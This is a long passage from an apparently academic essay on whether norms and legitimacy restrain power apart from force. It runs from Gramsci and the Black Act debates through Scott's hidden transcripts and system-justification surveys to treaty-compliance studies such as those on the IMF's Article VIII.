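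Gramsci didn't think a ruling class could win consent with sermons and newspapers alone. It also has to make real concessions, though it will not give up its control of production. Gramsci had seen this happen in Turin. In September 1920 several hundred thousand Italian metalworkers occupied their factories, and the prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, refused to send troops. According to a well-known story, he asked Giovanni Agnelli, the head of Fiat, whether he wanted the army to shell his factory, and Agnelli declined. Giolitti pressed the employers to raise wages and promised a law giving unions some control over management. The workers went back, the owners kept their factories, and the law never passed.

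In *Capitalism and Social Democracy* (1985), the political scientist Adam Przeworski worked out the material side of the argument. He argued that workers consent to capitalism when they can expect part of today's profits to raise their wages later, so nobody has to deceive them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker has twenty years left before she retires. She earns 100 a year now, and if her wage rises by 2 every year, she will earn 2,380 in all. If workers seized the factories, the disruption would cut her income to 60 for eight years, after which she would earn 140, for a total of 2,160. She therefore does better by leaving the owners alone. But if the owners stop raising wages, she will earn only 2,000 by leaving them alone, and she no longer has a reason to consent.

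In a 1970 essay, the French philosopher Louis Althusser distinguished the repressive state apparatus, such as the police and the army, which works mainly by force, from ideological state apparatuses, which work mainly by shaping beliefs and habits. He put schools, churches, families, unions and the press in the second group, and law in both. He thought schools mattered most because no other institution has nearly every child for so many hours. Althusser gave ideas a large role, but his account makes it hard to see how they could restrain the powerful, since he thought these institutions, even privately run ones, mostly reproduce the existing order.

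Nicos Poulantzas, a Greek Marxist working in Paris, came closer to an account of restraint in *Political Power and Social Classes* (1968). Capitalists compete, and each would gladly gain at the others' expense. A state that obeyed whichever of them was most influential would wreck the system they all depend on. To serve them as a class, it therefore needs some freedom from each of them, which Poulantzas called relative autonomy. Giolitti's refusal to clear the Fiat works fits this description, since he went against Agnelli's wishes, yet Agnelli kept his factory.

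The theory's weakness is that almost any policy can be made to fit it. Even a tax on employers can be explained as serving their long-term interests. In 1977 the American sociologist Fred Block proposed a mechanism that makes the claim easier to check. Officials need private investment for tax revenue and jobs, so they avoid frightening investors even when no investor has complained. On Block's account, a state that could get its revenue without investors would have much less reason to protect them.

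### The Black Act

British historians studied these questions through eighteenth-century criminal law. In October 1721 sixteen men, their faces blackened as a disguise, raided the Bishop of Winchester's deer park at Farnham. After a court sentenced two of them to the pillory and a year and a day in prison, the gang returned and took eleven more deer. A second group began raiding parks around Windsor Forest, and a gamekeeper's son died in one of the raids. The chief minister, Robert Walpole, encouraged the belief that these "Blacks" were plotting to restore the exiled Stuart kings. Historians still disagree about whether any of them were.

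Parliament passed the Black Act in May 1723, a month after its introduction. The Act made it a hanging offence to go armed and disguised in a forest or park. It also prescribed death for maiming cattle, cutting down planted trees, burning a barn or haystack, shooting at a person, and sending an anonymous letter that demanded money or venison. If a suspect ignored an order to surrender within forty days, the authorities could execute him without a trial.

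Counts of the new capital offences vary with the method. Brewer (1975) reported in *Riot acts* that E. P. Thompson counted fifty created "at a stroke". The legal historian Leon Radzinowicz reached more than 350 by distinguishing several kinds of offender for the same act. Parliament meant the Act to be temporary but kept most of it in force for a century.

Thompson told the story in *Whigs and Hunters* (1975). According to Cole's *An Unqualified Human Good* (2001), Thompson saw the conflict as one between two definitions of property. Foresters claimed a customary right to cut turf and forage, while forest officials wanted the ground for deer and landowners wanted to exclude everyone else. When Parliament and the courts sided with the landowners, people became criminals for doing what they had long believed they had a right to do, much like the Rhineland peasants who gathered firewood. Thompson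 presumed the Blacks were rough men and did not make heroes of them.

### Terror, justice and mercy

The historian Douglas Hay (1975), in *Property, Authority and the Criminal Law*, thought the Act was part of a larger puzzle. Between 1688 and 1820 the number of capital statutes grew from about 50 to more than 200, and almost all of them protected property. Yet executions in London and Middlesex fell from about 140 a year in the early seventeenth century to about 33 in the second half of the eighteenth. The king pardoned roughly half of those condemned. Reformers pointed out that milder and more certain punishments would catch more thieves, but Parliament repealed none of these statutes until 1808.

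Hay argued that landowners valued the criminal law for the authority it gave them as well as for protecting their goods. England had no regular police force, and the gentry did not want one. William Paley, a clergyman who defended the old system, warned rulers in 1785 that "the physical strength resides in the governed". In Hay's account, the courts made up for the rulers' weakness with a mixture of terror, formal justice and mercy.

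The law's terror was partly theatre. Twice a year judges rode into the county town with trumpeters and javelin men, and they put on a black cap to pronounce death sentences. Courts delivered formal justice by following the rules strictly. A prosecution could fail because the charge called the accused a "farmer" instead of a "yeoman". In 1760 the authorities hanged Lord Ferrers, an earl, for killing his steward, and for decades pamphleteers cited the case as proof that the law treated rich and poor alike.

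Mercy gave landowners personal power over the people around them. Victims brought most prosecutions themselves, so a gentleman could drop a case in return for a public apology, or write to the king on behalf of a condemned labourer. Judges also used mercy to manage crowds. During food riots at Warwick in 1756, Justice Willes condemned four men and ordered two of them executed. He told the other two that he would ask the king to pardon them if the riots stopped, and would hang them if the riots continued.

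Hay thought that the landowners gave up some of their security to maintain this system. Farmers and shopkeepers suffered more, because they had fewer servants to guard their goods. Most of his evidence that the system worked comes from the rulers' own letters and speeches. He admitted that the poor may only have been pretending to accept the system, a doubt that James Scott later turned into a general criticism of the concept of hegemony.

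### Langbein's evidence from the Old Bailey

John Langbein, an American legal historian, thought Hay had misread the courts. In *Albion's Fatal Flaws* (1983) he examined 177 cases from four sessions of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, between 1754 and 1756, using printed trial reports and the shorthand notes of one of the judges, Sir Dudley Ryder.

The people who brought these cases were mostly small shopkeepers, artisans and innkeepers, which does not fit the picture of gentlemen using prosecution to win deference. Juries were also lenient, acquitting 84 of the 203 accused. In the October 1754 session, 14 of the 31 guilty verdicts were for a lesser offence or an understated value of the goods, which usually saved the thief from the gallows. Langbein asked why a ruling class that wanted to terrorise the poor would leave such decisions to tradesmen.

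Langbein also disputed Hay's claim that connections decided who received a pardon. Ryder refused to reprieve the highway robber Richard Tickner, although the Speaker of the House of Commons and the lord lieutenant of Surrey both asked him to, and the king let Tickner hang. Thomas Rolf, an unemployed man with a pregnant wife, had robbed a woman politely and apologised to her. Ryder sympathised with him, and Rolf received a free pardon. Langbein used the historian Peter King's figures on the reasons given in pardon cases between 1784 and 1787.

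| Reason given | Times mentioned |
|---|---|
| Good character or past conduct | 126 |
| Youth, old age or infirmity | 61 |
| Circumstances of the crime | 56 |
| Poverty | 33 |
| Respectability of the convict or his family | 13 |

This evidence seriously damages Hay's claim that a "ruling-class conspiracy" ran the courts. It is weaker on pardons than it looks, because counting reasons does not show how much weight each one carried, and Ryder was only one judge. Langbein also conceded that the game laws were class-based and arbitrary. The Black Act grew out of quarrels over deer, so evidence from ordinary theft trials in London has little bearing on it.

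His results may even support Thompson's argument. If the courts mostly protected ordinary people's belongings and weighed evidence fairly, ordinary people had good reason to accept them. Their acceptance would be consent with a material basis, as Przeworski described it.

Langbein also objected to Hay's method, which he called "the legitimation trick," because no evidence could count against it. Hay read fair trials as a way of making the system look legitimate, but he could have read unfair trials as plain oppression. The hanging of Lord Ferrers fits the theory, and so would a rule that lords could kill their servants freely.

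If rulers followed legal rules to persuade people, they should have followed them most closely where the public was watching. Hay reports that judges at the public assizes were strict about procedure, while many magistrates hearing game cases at home convicted on flimsy evidence. Parliament also kept poaching and smuggling cases away from juries, which it did not trust to convict. This pattern fits the theory, although magistrates who owned land had another reason to be harsh on poachers.

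### Thompson's argument

While finishing *Whigs and Hunters*, Thompson seems to have come close to dismissing law as an instrument of class power. His widow, the historian Dorothy Thompson, told Cole that she had argued with her husband about this and that he then rethought the question. The book's conclusion surprised many of his fellow Marxists. Thompson still called the Black Act a bad law made by bad legislators, but he wrote that the rule of law itself was "an unqualified human good". His reasoning can be set out in four steps, although he left the first mostly unstated.

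1. Rulers who cannot compel everyone by force need people to accept their rule as rightful.
2. Law wins this acceptance only if it seems just.
3. Law cannot seem just unless courts follow their own rules and sometimes find against the powerful.
4. So rulers who use law to win acceptance must put up with some decisions against themselves.

Thompson argued that rulers become "prisoners of their own rhetoric". He pointed out that tenants who could afford a lawyer occasionally won their cases. His claim is stronger than Poulantzas's because it explains why a court might hurt the ruling class as a whole as well as some of its members.

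Law has to seem just, but only to the people whose support the rulers need. In 1951 the South African government took mixed-race voters in the Cape off the common electoral roll, and in 1952 the highest court struck down the act because Parliament had not used the procedure that the constitution required. The government could have ignored the judges, but instead it enlarged both the court and the Senate, and it got its way in 1956. Most Black South Africans had little reason to think the courts fair, and the government was not trying to convince them. It needed the support of white voters, officials and judges, so the law delayed it by several years and then gave mixed-race voters no further protection.

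The weakest step in Thompson's argument is the claim that law cannot seem just without sometimes being just. A few just verdicts can be enough if people hear a lot about them. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books called the occasional punishment of a member of the ruling class "shrewd tokenism". Hanging Ferrers did almost no harm to other landowners, whereas letting juries acquit poachers would have lost them a lot of game. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that villagers have the better claim in 100 disputes with landowners, and that the courts need to find for them in only 5 to seem just. Thompson's argument would be valid, and the landowners would still win 95 disputes they ought to lose. The courts would have to find for villagers more often where trials are public and the neighbours know the facts, so secrecy helps a ruler who wants a reputation for justice while doing little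 of it.

The conclusion also has a limit, because courts that apply the law faithfully will apply bad laws faithfully too. Parliament took the foresters' customary rights by statute, so a judge who followed the rules had to enforce the loss. Thompson accepted this. Cole reads him as meaning little more by "the rule of law" than that legal rules apply equally to everyone and actually limit those in power. Such a system protects owners fairly well from a minister who simply wants their land, but much less from a majority in Parliament that redefines what they own.

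In *The Rule of Law* (1977), Morton Horwitz, a historian of American law, criticized Thompson's praise for the rule of law. He agreed that law restrains power but, as Cole reports, objected that it also "prevents power's benevolent exercise". He thought that when the same rules apply to everyone, the rich and shrewd can use them better, and people stop asking whether the results are fair. The American Supreme Court's decision in *Lochner v. New York* (1905) illustrates the complaint. The court struck down New York's limit of sixty hours a week for bakery workers because it interfered with the freedom of employers and workers to make contracts, although a baker who needed the job had little of that freedom in practice.

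Thompson could grant all of this, since he also thought that law hides inequality. But he was comparing rule under law with rule by people whom no law restrains, who are free to be benevolent but also free to take what they like. Horwitz and Thompson agree that legal norms constrain power. Horwitz's complaint depends on this, because rules that had no effect could not obstruct reform.

### Where nobody needs persuading

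In Thompson's argument, rulers have a reason to respect the law only as long as they need their subjects' acceptance. Eighteenth-century English gentlemen needed it because they had no police and the poor outnumbered them. Some of the same class owned plantations in Jamaica, where enslaved people rose in Tacky's Revolt in 1760, the year of Ferrers's execution. The colonial authorities burned some of the captured rebels alive and hung others in irons to starve. Enslaved people in Jamaica had no right to a jury. The planters depended on their labour far more than an English landowner depended on any one villager, but they could extract it with whips and soldiers. Dependence therefore protected people only where they could withhold what the powerful needed. The comparison is imperfect because the planters also thought of Africans as property, and their racism might have kept the enslaved out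 of the courts even if force had been scarce.

Thompson also had an argument that does not rely on an audience. He thought the law had shaped how England's rulers saw themselves. When radical writers used constitutional language against them in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, he wrote, the rulers could have ruled by force but gave way to the law because they were unwilling to "shatter their own self-image". This is a norm cost in the sum from the first section, and it could remain even if resistance fell to zero. But the rulers also faced large and angry crowds, with the French Revolution fresh in their memory, so they had good reason to give way whatever they thought of themselves.

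## Whether subordinate people believe in the order they obey

Hay and Thompson both supposed that England's rulers needed the poor to think the law was just. The British sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner argued in *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980) that social order has seldom depended on what the poor think of it. They were attacking a view they found in Gramsci, Althusser, Poulantzas and other Marxists. *Ideology and Classes*, a summary of an earlier article by Abercrombie and Turner, describes this view as the claim that one set of beliefs is dominant in most societies, and that subordinate classes absorb it and so tend not to develop radical dissent.

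Abercrombie, Hill and Turner agreed that ruling classes usually have an ideology, but they denied that it had spread far among subordinate classes. They thought it mainly affected the ruling class itself.

### Beliefs that kept estates together

The Church in medieval Europe had limited means of teaching peasants to accept their place. Many parish priests had little education, the Mass was in Latin, and villagers mixed Christian worship with charms and older customs. Lords got rents and labour from peasants mainly through force and their control of the land.

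Catholic teaching mattered more in the lord's own household. A landed family could keep its estate whole only if it passed to a single, undisputed heir. The Church taught that marriage was for life, that wives must be faithful and that children born outside marriage had no claim, which made the heir easier to identify. According to *The New Questions of Subjectivity*, a review of the book by the Swedish sociologist Göran Therborn, the book treats this contribution to the inheritance of land as the main way religion helped the feudal economy to work.

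The argument about inheritance is plausible but one-sided. The anthropologist Jack Goody pointed out in 1983 that the Church also forbade marriage between cousins, discouraged adoption and would not let a man replace a childless wife. These rules left more families without an heir, and their land often went to the Church.

In early nineteenth-century Britain the philosophical radicals, followers of Jeremy Bentham, attacked the old idea that authority came from natural law and instead judged institutions by their usefulness. Their ideas suited manufacturers, but Abercrombie, Hill and Turner argued that working-class culture took in very little of them. The short schooling of most working-class children before the 1870s supports this, as do the more than three million signatures on the Chartist petition of 1842, which demanded the vote for working men.

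Abercrombie, Hill and Turner argue that by the time schools and television could reach nearly everyone, after 1945, the ruling class no longer had a single message to send. Governments that believed in private enterprise also ran a welfare state, and large companies recognised trade unions. Salaried managers ran many of these companies, so wealthy families had less need of strict rules about wives and heirs to keep capital together. The three concluded that "late capitalism operates largely without ideology". In their view, workers turn up because they need the wages, a pressure Marx called the "dull compulsion of economic relations".

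Therborn independently concluded that belief in the rulers' right to rule does little to keep the ruled in order. But he complained that Abercrombie, Hill and Turner had named the dominant ideology thesis themselves and defined it in three different ways, so it is hard to say whose theory they had refuted. This objection is strongest for Gramsci, whose account of hegemony included material concessions as well as ideas.

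Margaret Thatcher's governments then spent the 1980s campaigning for private enterprise and self-reliance. Looking back after a decade, Hill acknowledged that this seemed to challenge what he and his colleagues had written. Yet the British Social Attitudes surveys suggest that the campaign failed to persuade most people on the central question of tax and spending. The share who wanted higher taxes and more spending on health, education and benefits rose from about a third in 1983 to more than half by 1990.

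### Workers' inconsistent answers

The sociologist Michael Mann had collected evidence of this kind earlier, in *The Social Cohesion of Liberal Democracy* (1970). He compared many British and American surveys, sorting their statements by whether agreement supported the existing order or went against it. Workers often agreed with critical statements about everyday life, such as that there is one law for the rich and another for the poor, but were more likely to side with the existing order when a statement was abstract. Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril found the same split in a 1964 American survey. About half their respondents were conservative in their general views of government, while almost two-thirds favoured most of the federal programmes in the survey.

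Mann distinguished normative acceptance, in which people think their position is right, from pragmatic acceptance, in which they comply because they see no realistic alternative. He thought most working-class acceptance was pragmatic, and that only people who share in power need a consistent set of values about society.

These findings also fit Gramsci, who wrote in prison that a worker can have two contradictory outlooks, one implied by what he does with his workmates and another he has absorbed uncritically. This inconsistency may be enough to keep a ruling class in power. Workers who resent their boss but can't connect their resentment to a general idea of how to run things differently are unlikely to replace him.

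In his next book, Mann asked how likely revolution was in western Europe and drew on French writing about 1968 (reviewed for a socialist journal in Barker, 1973, *Consciousness and Action*). In May of that year several million French workers went on strike, many occupying their factories, and most went back within a few weeks after winning higher wages. People who comply pragmatically might well behave like this, stopping work when it looks possible and returning when the terms improve.

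### A village in Kedah

People may tell a survey interviewer something different from what they say among themselves. Between 1978 and 1980 the American political scientist James Scott lived in a village of about seventy households on the rice plain of Kedah, in Malaysia. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) he called it Sedaka to protect the villagers.

Irrigation had recently let the villagers grow two crops a year, and at first the poor benefited from the extra work. Then the larger farmers began to hire combine harvesters. By 1980 the machines were cutting most of the region's rice, and poor families had lost much of the harvest work they depended on.

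Nobody rebelled, but Scott recorded smaller acts of resistance. Sacks of rice disappeared from the fields at night. Threshers left some grain on the stalks, knowing that their wives and children would glean it. Villagers paid only a small part of the official grain tithe. They called one grasping landowner "Haji Broom" behind his back. Women who transplanted rice in gangs tried to boycott farmers who had used the machines, but only through hints and excuses, and they gave in when the farmers threatened to bring in outside labour.

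The rich and the poor in Sedaka spoke of the same duties. A well-off farmer was supposed to advance wages, give alms and invite his neighbours to feasts. Large farmers had done these things when they needed many workers at harvest, and they did less once machines had replaced those workers. They justified this by saying that they were not really rich, or that labour had been too scarce to do without machines. They rarely said that the duty had lapsed. The poor appealed to the old standard to shame them, with modest results. Large farmers thus kept acknowledging the norm but did less to honour it once they depended less on the poor for labour, as the subtler form of the epiphenomenal thesis predicts.

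### The mask

Scott (1990), in *Domination and the arts of resistance*, extended the argument to slaves, serfs and members of low castes. He called what subordinates and their superiors say and do in each other's presence the public transcript. The hidden transcript is what each side says out of the other's hearing, in the slave quarters or the tavern, or among officials after the petitioners have gone home. Fear widens the difference between them. "The more menacing the power, the thicker the mask," Scott writes (quoted in Logan Cochrane's *Thought Provokers*). *Dans le dos du pouvoir*, a French review by Chantraine (2008), summarizes Scott's view that living under tyranny is more a matter of having to hold back one's anger in public, while resisting behind the backs of the powerful, than of being taken in by an ideology.

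False consciousness is the Marxist term for beliefs that keep people from seeing their own interests. Scott distinguished two versions of it. In the thick version, subordinate people believe the order they live under is just, and in the thin version they believe only that it is inevitable.

Scott rejected the thick version, in which subordinates believe in the values that justify their subordination. Subordinates have good reason to act as if they agree, and their superiors have good reason to believe the act, so the written record would be full of apparent consent even if subordinates privately disagreed. Even those who accept the official ideals can use them against their rulers. In 1861 peasants at Bezdna, in Russia, refused to work for their landlords because they believed the tsar had granted them full freedom and the nobles were hiding it. Soldiers shot dozens of them. The peasants,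 or at least their spokesmen, professed complete loyalty to the tsar while defying everyone who acted in his name.

The thin version is more plausible, but Scott thought it was mostly wrong too. People who have never seen another social order can still imagine theirs turned upside down. During the English rising of 1381, the preacher John Ball asked, "When Adam delved and Eve span, who was then the gentleman?" Scott also noticed that peasants often rebelled when they had almost no chance of winning, so if they misjudged what was possible, they were too hopeful.

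He did allow two exceptions. People may come to accept their subordination if they can expect to hold the higher position themselves one day, as young men do where elders rule. They may also accept it if their superiors isolate them from one another and watch them constantly, as in some prison camps, because a hidden transcript needs at least two people who can talk in private.

The table sets out what each view leads us to expect when a safe alternative appears.

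| What the person thinks | Why she obeys | When a safe alternative appears |
|---|---|---|
| The order is just | She thinks she ought to | She goes on obeying |
| The order is inevitable | She knows of no other way to live | She hesitates, and may follow others |
| The order is unjust and could be different | She fears punishment or needs the wage | She stops obeying |

Events in East Germany in 1989 came fairly close to a test of whether people believed in the order they obeyed. In September Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and tens of thousands left. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police and troops did not shoot. A month later the government opened the Berlin Wall. People who thought the order just would probably not have abandoned it so quickly. But most East Germans could watch West German television, so they had always known of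 an alternative, unlike most of the peasants and slaves Scott wrote about.

### Power that shapes wants

The British political theorist Steven Lukes had defended something close to the thick version in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He argued that the most effective use of power is to shape what people want, so that they never form a grievance. Amartya Sen cited a survey that fits this claim, taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. About 48 per cent of widowers called themselves ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows in Bengal generally had harder lives. Perhaps the widows had learned to expect so little that they thought themselves well. Scott could answer that they had learned not to complain to strangers, which would also fit the survey.

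The political sociologist John Gaventa, in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), studied an Appalachian valley where a British-owned company held most of the land and had put down protest for generations. He thought repeated defeat had taught people to stop trying, and in time to stop thinking they could change their situation. In 1969 the area's miners voted overwhelmingly to keep Tony Boyle as president of their union, though he had done little for their safety. Gaventa took this as a sign of how deeply dependence had affected them. The vote may also have reflected fear, since officials of the local union district helped arrange the murder of Boyle's opponent three weeks later.

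When the company lost some of its power over the valley, some people there began to organise. Gaventa took this as evidence that power had kept them quiet before, and it probably had. But people who had been afraid all along, without believing in the order, would also have spoken up when it became safer.

Timothy Mitchell, a political theorist who works on the Middle East, criticised Scott more fundamentally in 1990. He argued that Scott pictures each person as having an inner self that power can't enter, so that a landlord can control what a tenant does but the tenant's opinions remain his own. Yet a tenant learns to speak, to be ashamed and to judge a fair rent in a village that landlords dominate, and he keeps these habits when the landlord is absent. The poor of Sedaka, for instance, demanded generosity from the rich, but few of them disputed that the rich should own the land. Mitchell's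 point seems right, but it concerns where people's standards come from, and people can still condemn a landlord by standards that landlords helped to form.

### What surveys of the disadvantaged find

Psychologists have debated a stronger claim than any of these, that the people at the bottom justify the social order more than anyone else does. The claim grew out of system justification theory, which the American psychologist John Jost developed with colleagues from 1994. According to the theory, people want to think well of themselves, their own group and the society they depend on. A poor person therefore faces a conflict, because the system treats her badly and she helps to keep it in place by going along with it. She can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the system is fair. In 2003 Jost and three co-authors reported American survey data that seemed to support the claim.

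Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, tested whether people of lower status were more likely to see the system as legitimate, using data on 151,794 people from two long-running American surveys and the multi-country World Values Survey. Most of his average estimates showed the reverse or an effect close to zero. If the argument about discomfort is right, the pattern should also be stronger in very unequal countries and in countries with extensive civil liberties, where people can less easily tell themselves that they had no choice. Brandt found weak evidence for this, no evidence, or evidence against it.

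Education was an exception. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the status-legitimacy hypothesis*, point out that in Brandt's data less educated people justified the system more, whereas people who placed themselves in a lower class justified it less. They suggest that higher education may make people more critical. They also report Jost's reply that his theory never claimed the disadvantaged generally believe in the system more strongly than the advantaged. But in 2004 he and his co-authors had called the most disadvantaged "the most likely to support, defend, and justify existing social systems".

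Newer findings mostly match Brandt's. Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, collected new data from 12,788 people in 30 countries. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung status ladder and answered questions about whether society was fair and whether they trusted its institutions. People on the top rung scored higher on these questions than people on the bottom rung, by about 15 per cent of the scale. The relation between status and perceived legitimacy was positive in every country, though its size varied. Most participants were students, and none lived in Africa.

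Valdes, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural test of competing hypotheses about system justification*, used a broader sample of 24,009 people in 42 countries, several of them African. Richer and better-educated people again justified the system more, but only slightly. People on both the left and the right justified it more when the party they favoured was in power.

A survey of 48,802 people in 28 countries had seemed to support the status legitimacy hypothesis, which holds that lower-status people can justify the system more than higher-status people do. Owuamalam, Caricati and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Re-Examining Buchel et al.'s (2021) Test of the Status Legitimacy Hypothesis*. They often found that higher-status people justified the system more, even in very unequal countries, though greater inequality sometimes narrowed the gap. *Across borders and time*,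 a thesis that includes a study of New Zealand's 2023 election, found that most people's views of the system followed their interests. But some disadvantaged voters whose side had lost kept defending the system, and the best explanation was that they felt it was under threat.

All of these studies compare people at the bottom with people at the top. They would give the same result if everyone approved of the system and the rich approved a little more. The studies count strongly against the idea that the disadvantaged are the keenest believers, but they don't show that the disadvantaged disbelieve. The 2020 study gives some idea of the absolute level of belief. Its participants on average mildly disagreed with statements such as "In general, I find society to be fair", scoring −0.64 on a scale from −3 to +3.

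In that study, people who placed themselves low on the ladder were also more likely to call the system legitimate if they thought it possible to rise, much as Scott's first exception would suggest. They were less likely to do so if they thought the hierarchy would be hard to change. Seeing inequality as permanent evidently did not lead them to see it as fair, so the thin version of false consciousness can hold without the thick one.

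Scott would distrust the surveys anyway, since an interviewer hears the public transcript. Valdes and colleagues note that Brandt found more approval of the system in countries with restrictive governments, where people also have the most reason to hide their views. A list experiment is one way around this. Researchers ask people how many politicians on a list they support, without asking which ones, and add one sensitive name to the list for half of them. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who support that person, without anyone having to admit it. In early 2015 Timothy Frye and three colleagues used the method in Russia and estimated that about 80 per cent of people supported Vladimir Putin, within ten percentage points of what people said when asked directly. Some people did hide their views, but not many, at least when asked about a popular president in the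 year after he annexed Crimea.

### Whose belief matters

Subordinate people believe in the order they live under to varying degrees, usually somewhat less than the people above them do. Where they obey mainly because they have no alternative, their belief adds little to their obedience. It can still make them easier to rule, because a landlord whose tenants think the rent is fair loses less grain to theft. But in Sedaka, theft and gossip did not stop any combine harvester for long.

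On this evidence, legitimacy has most of its effect among rulers, staff and owners. Weber made the same point about staff, and Leipzig in 1989 supports him. The marchers' opinions mattered that evening because the men with guns were unwilling to shoot. Mann thought people who share in power need consistent values, and in the surveys these people approve of the system slightly more than others do.

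Owners' shared beliefs can protect property very effectively, but mainly the property of people they recognise as owners. When English landowners enclosed common land in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, they usually did it by private Act of Parliament. Parliament generally expected the consent of those who held three-quarters or four-fifths of the land, so in a parish of 1,000 acres, a squire with 800 could supply it almost alone. Commissioners then gave each proprietor a compact plot in exchange for his scattered strips and common rights. Cottagers who had grazed a cow on the common by custom, but could not prove a legal right, usually received nothing.

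## How to measure the effect of a norm apart from the power behind it

The squire with 800 acres had both a recognised title to his land and influence over Parliament, and the cottager with one cow had neither. Comparing them therefore cannot show whether the squire kept his land because his neighbours thought it was his or because he was the most powerful man in the parish.

In the historical record, a norm and the power behind it tend to appear and disappear together, which makes their effects hard to separate. People who can defend what they hold usually persuade others to recognise it, and people who can't often find that the law never counted them as owners. Hurd pointed out that compliance alone doesn't show why people complied.

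### Four kinds of case

Suppose a researcher found 400 occasions on which a ruler could have profited by seizing a weaker neighbour's land. On half of them, a protector would have punished the seizure. On half, the ruler and his staff believed that the land rightly belonged to the neighbour. The two conditions are independent, so there are four groups of 100 occasions. The table gives the percentage of occasions in each group on which the ruler left the land alone. All the figures are invented.

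| | Norm | No norm |
|---|---|---|
| Power to punish seizure | 90 | 70 |
| No power to punish seizure | 40 | 10 |

The norm adds 20 points when a protector is present and 30 when none is. The protector adds 50 points where people hold the norm and 60 where they don't. But most historical cases have both (90) or neither (10). A researcher who has only those cases sees a gap of 80 points and can't tell how much of it comes from belief in the norm and how much from fear of the protector.

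The strongest version of the view that norms have no effect of their own predicts that rulers restrained only by a norm behave like rulers restrained by nothing. If it were right, the 40 in the table would be a 10. This comparison is the cleanest test because no ruler in the bottom row fears a protector, but it works only if the rulers in both groups have the same amount to gain. North Sentinel Island doesn't meet that condition because India has so little to gain there.

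### When power produces the norm

The four groups were the same size only because the researcher chose them that way. In practice, a strong protector probably makes people more likely to come to regard the land as the neighbour's. Suppose 100 rulers face a protector and 80 of them hold the norm, while 100 face no protector and 20 hold it. The rates in the table still apply.

Among the rulers who hold the norm, 80 per cent now spare the land (72 rulers who face a protector and 8 who don't), compared with 22 per cent of those who don't hold it. The difference is 58 points, but the norm itself adds only 20 or 30. Most of the rulers who hold the norm also face a protector, so the simple comparison includes some of the protector's effect.

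The researcher can correct this by comparing only rulers who face the same threat, which controls for power. She then recovers the 20 and the 30. These figures show what would change without the belief, which is the question raised by the case of Huxley's frog.

A researcher might instead want to know how much power matters. Of the rulers who face a protector, 86 per cent spare the land, against 16 per cent of those who face none, so the protector's total effect is 70 percentage points. If she controls for the norm by comparing only rulers who hold the same belief, she finds an effect of only 50 or 60 points. This understates how much power matters, because it leaves out the 10 to 20 points that the protector produces by making rulers more likely to hold the norm.

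A realist who says that power accounts for 70 points and a constructivist who says that the norm adds 20 or 30 can both be right about the same rulers. Even if the norm gets all its force from the power behind it, removing the norm could still change what the rulers do.

### Treaties that states would have kept anyway

Treaties offer a large body of evidence because governments publish their promises and other people record what those governments do. Scholars were slow to use this evidence. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, attributes the delay to the predominance of realism after the Second World War, which marginalized the study of compliance.

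By the early 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists, including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, had reported that states kept most of their treaties with very little enforcement. They attributed most violations to vague wording, a lack of administrative capacity or sudden economic change, and recommended advice and mediation instead of punishment. Their findings seemed to supply a kind of case that is rare in history, in which states follow a norm even though nobody can punish them for breaking it.

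Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the record of compliance but disputed the conclusion drawn from it. They imagined a school board member who cut her orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent. She attends concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, hears few mistakes in either, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her own orchestras switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to negotiate, and they seldom spend years on one they expect to break.

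Downs and colleagues argued that judging a record of compliance requires knowing the treaty's depth, which they measure by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrated this with a model of two countries that each charge a tariff of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more for a while if it cheats. The only deterrent is the threat that the other country will return to high tariffs for some number of periods. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With an interest rate of 5 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent, but even a threat to retaliate for ever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

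On this argument, a shallow treaty needs almost no enforcement, so a good record of compliance with it is little evidence of whether states would keep a demanding one. Downs and colleagues showed that good compliance could occur without a sense of obligation, but not that obligation has no effect. They left it out of their model, as Goldsmith and Posner left it out of a state's interests.

### The International Monetary Fund's Article VIII

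A better test needs a rule that some states have accepted and others have not, and a record of how both behaved. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, has both. Governments that accept Article VIII of its founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, so they must let an importer who owes money abroad obtain the foreign currency to pay. Governments choose when to accept the article and cannot withdraw afterwards. Only about half had accepted it within 31 years of joining the IMF. The IMF rarely punishes violations, partly because members who vote for a penalty may fear one themselves.

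Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, compared 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, controlling for economic growth, trade shocks, reserves and several other pressures that lead governments to restrict payments. The probability of imposing restrictions was 0.87 for a country that had not accepted Article VIII and 0.69 for an otherwise similar country that had. The gap was widest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country had last restricted payments. After five years without restrictions it was about two points, because by then hardly any country reimposed them, whether or not it had accepted Article VIII.

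Simmons thought that governments kept their promise not to impose restrictions because they wanted to protect their reputation with investors and traders. Pressure from the IMF doesn't explain the pattern, since countries borrowing from the Fund were more likely to impose restrictions. She asked how anyone could be sure that such rules were not "epiphenomenal", and conceded that proof might be impossible. She acknowledged that governments did not accept the commitment at random, but her estimate of its effect did not account for this.

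von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, took up that gap with the same data. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years on record, and the others did so in 76 per cent. To show why this difference could mislead, von Stein asks readers to imagine doctors who let people decide for themselves whether to take a new drug. The sick take it, the healthy don't, and a comparison of the two groups says nothing about the drug. In the case of Article VIII the healthy were the ones who took the drug. The IMF usually urged a government to accept the article only after it had removed most of its restrictions.

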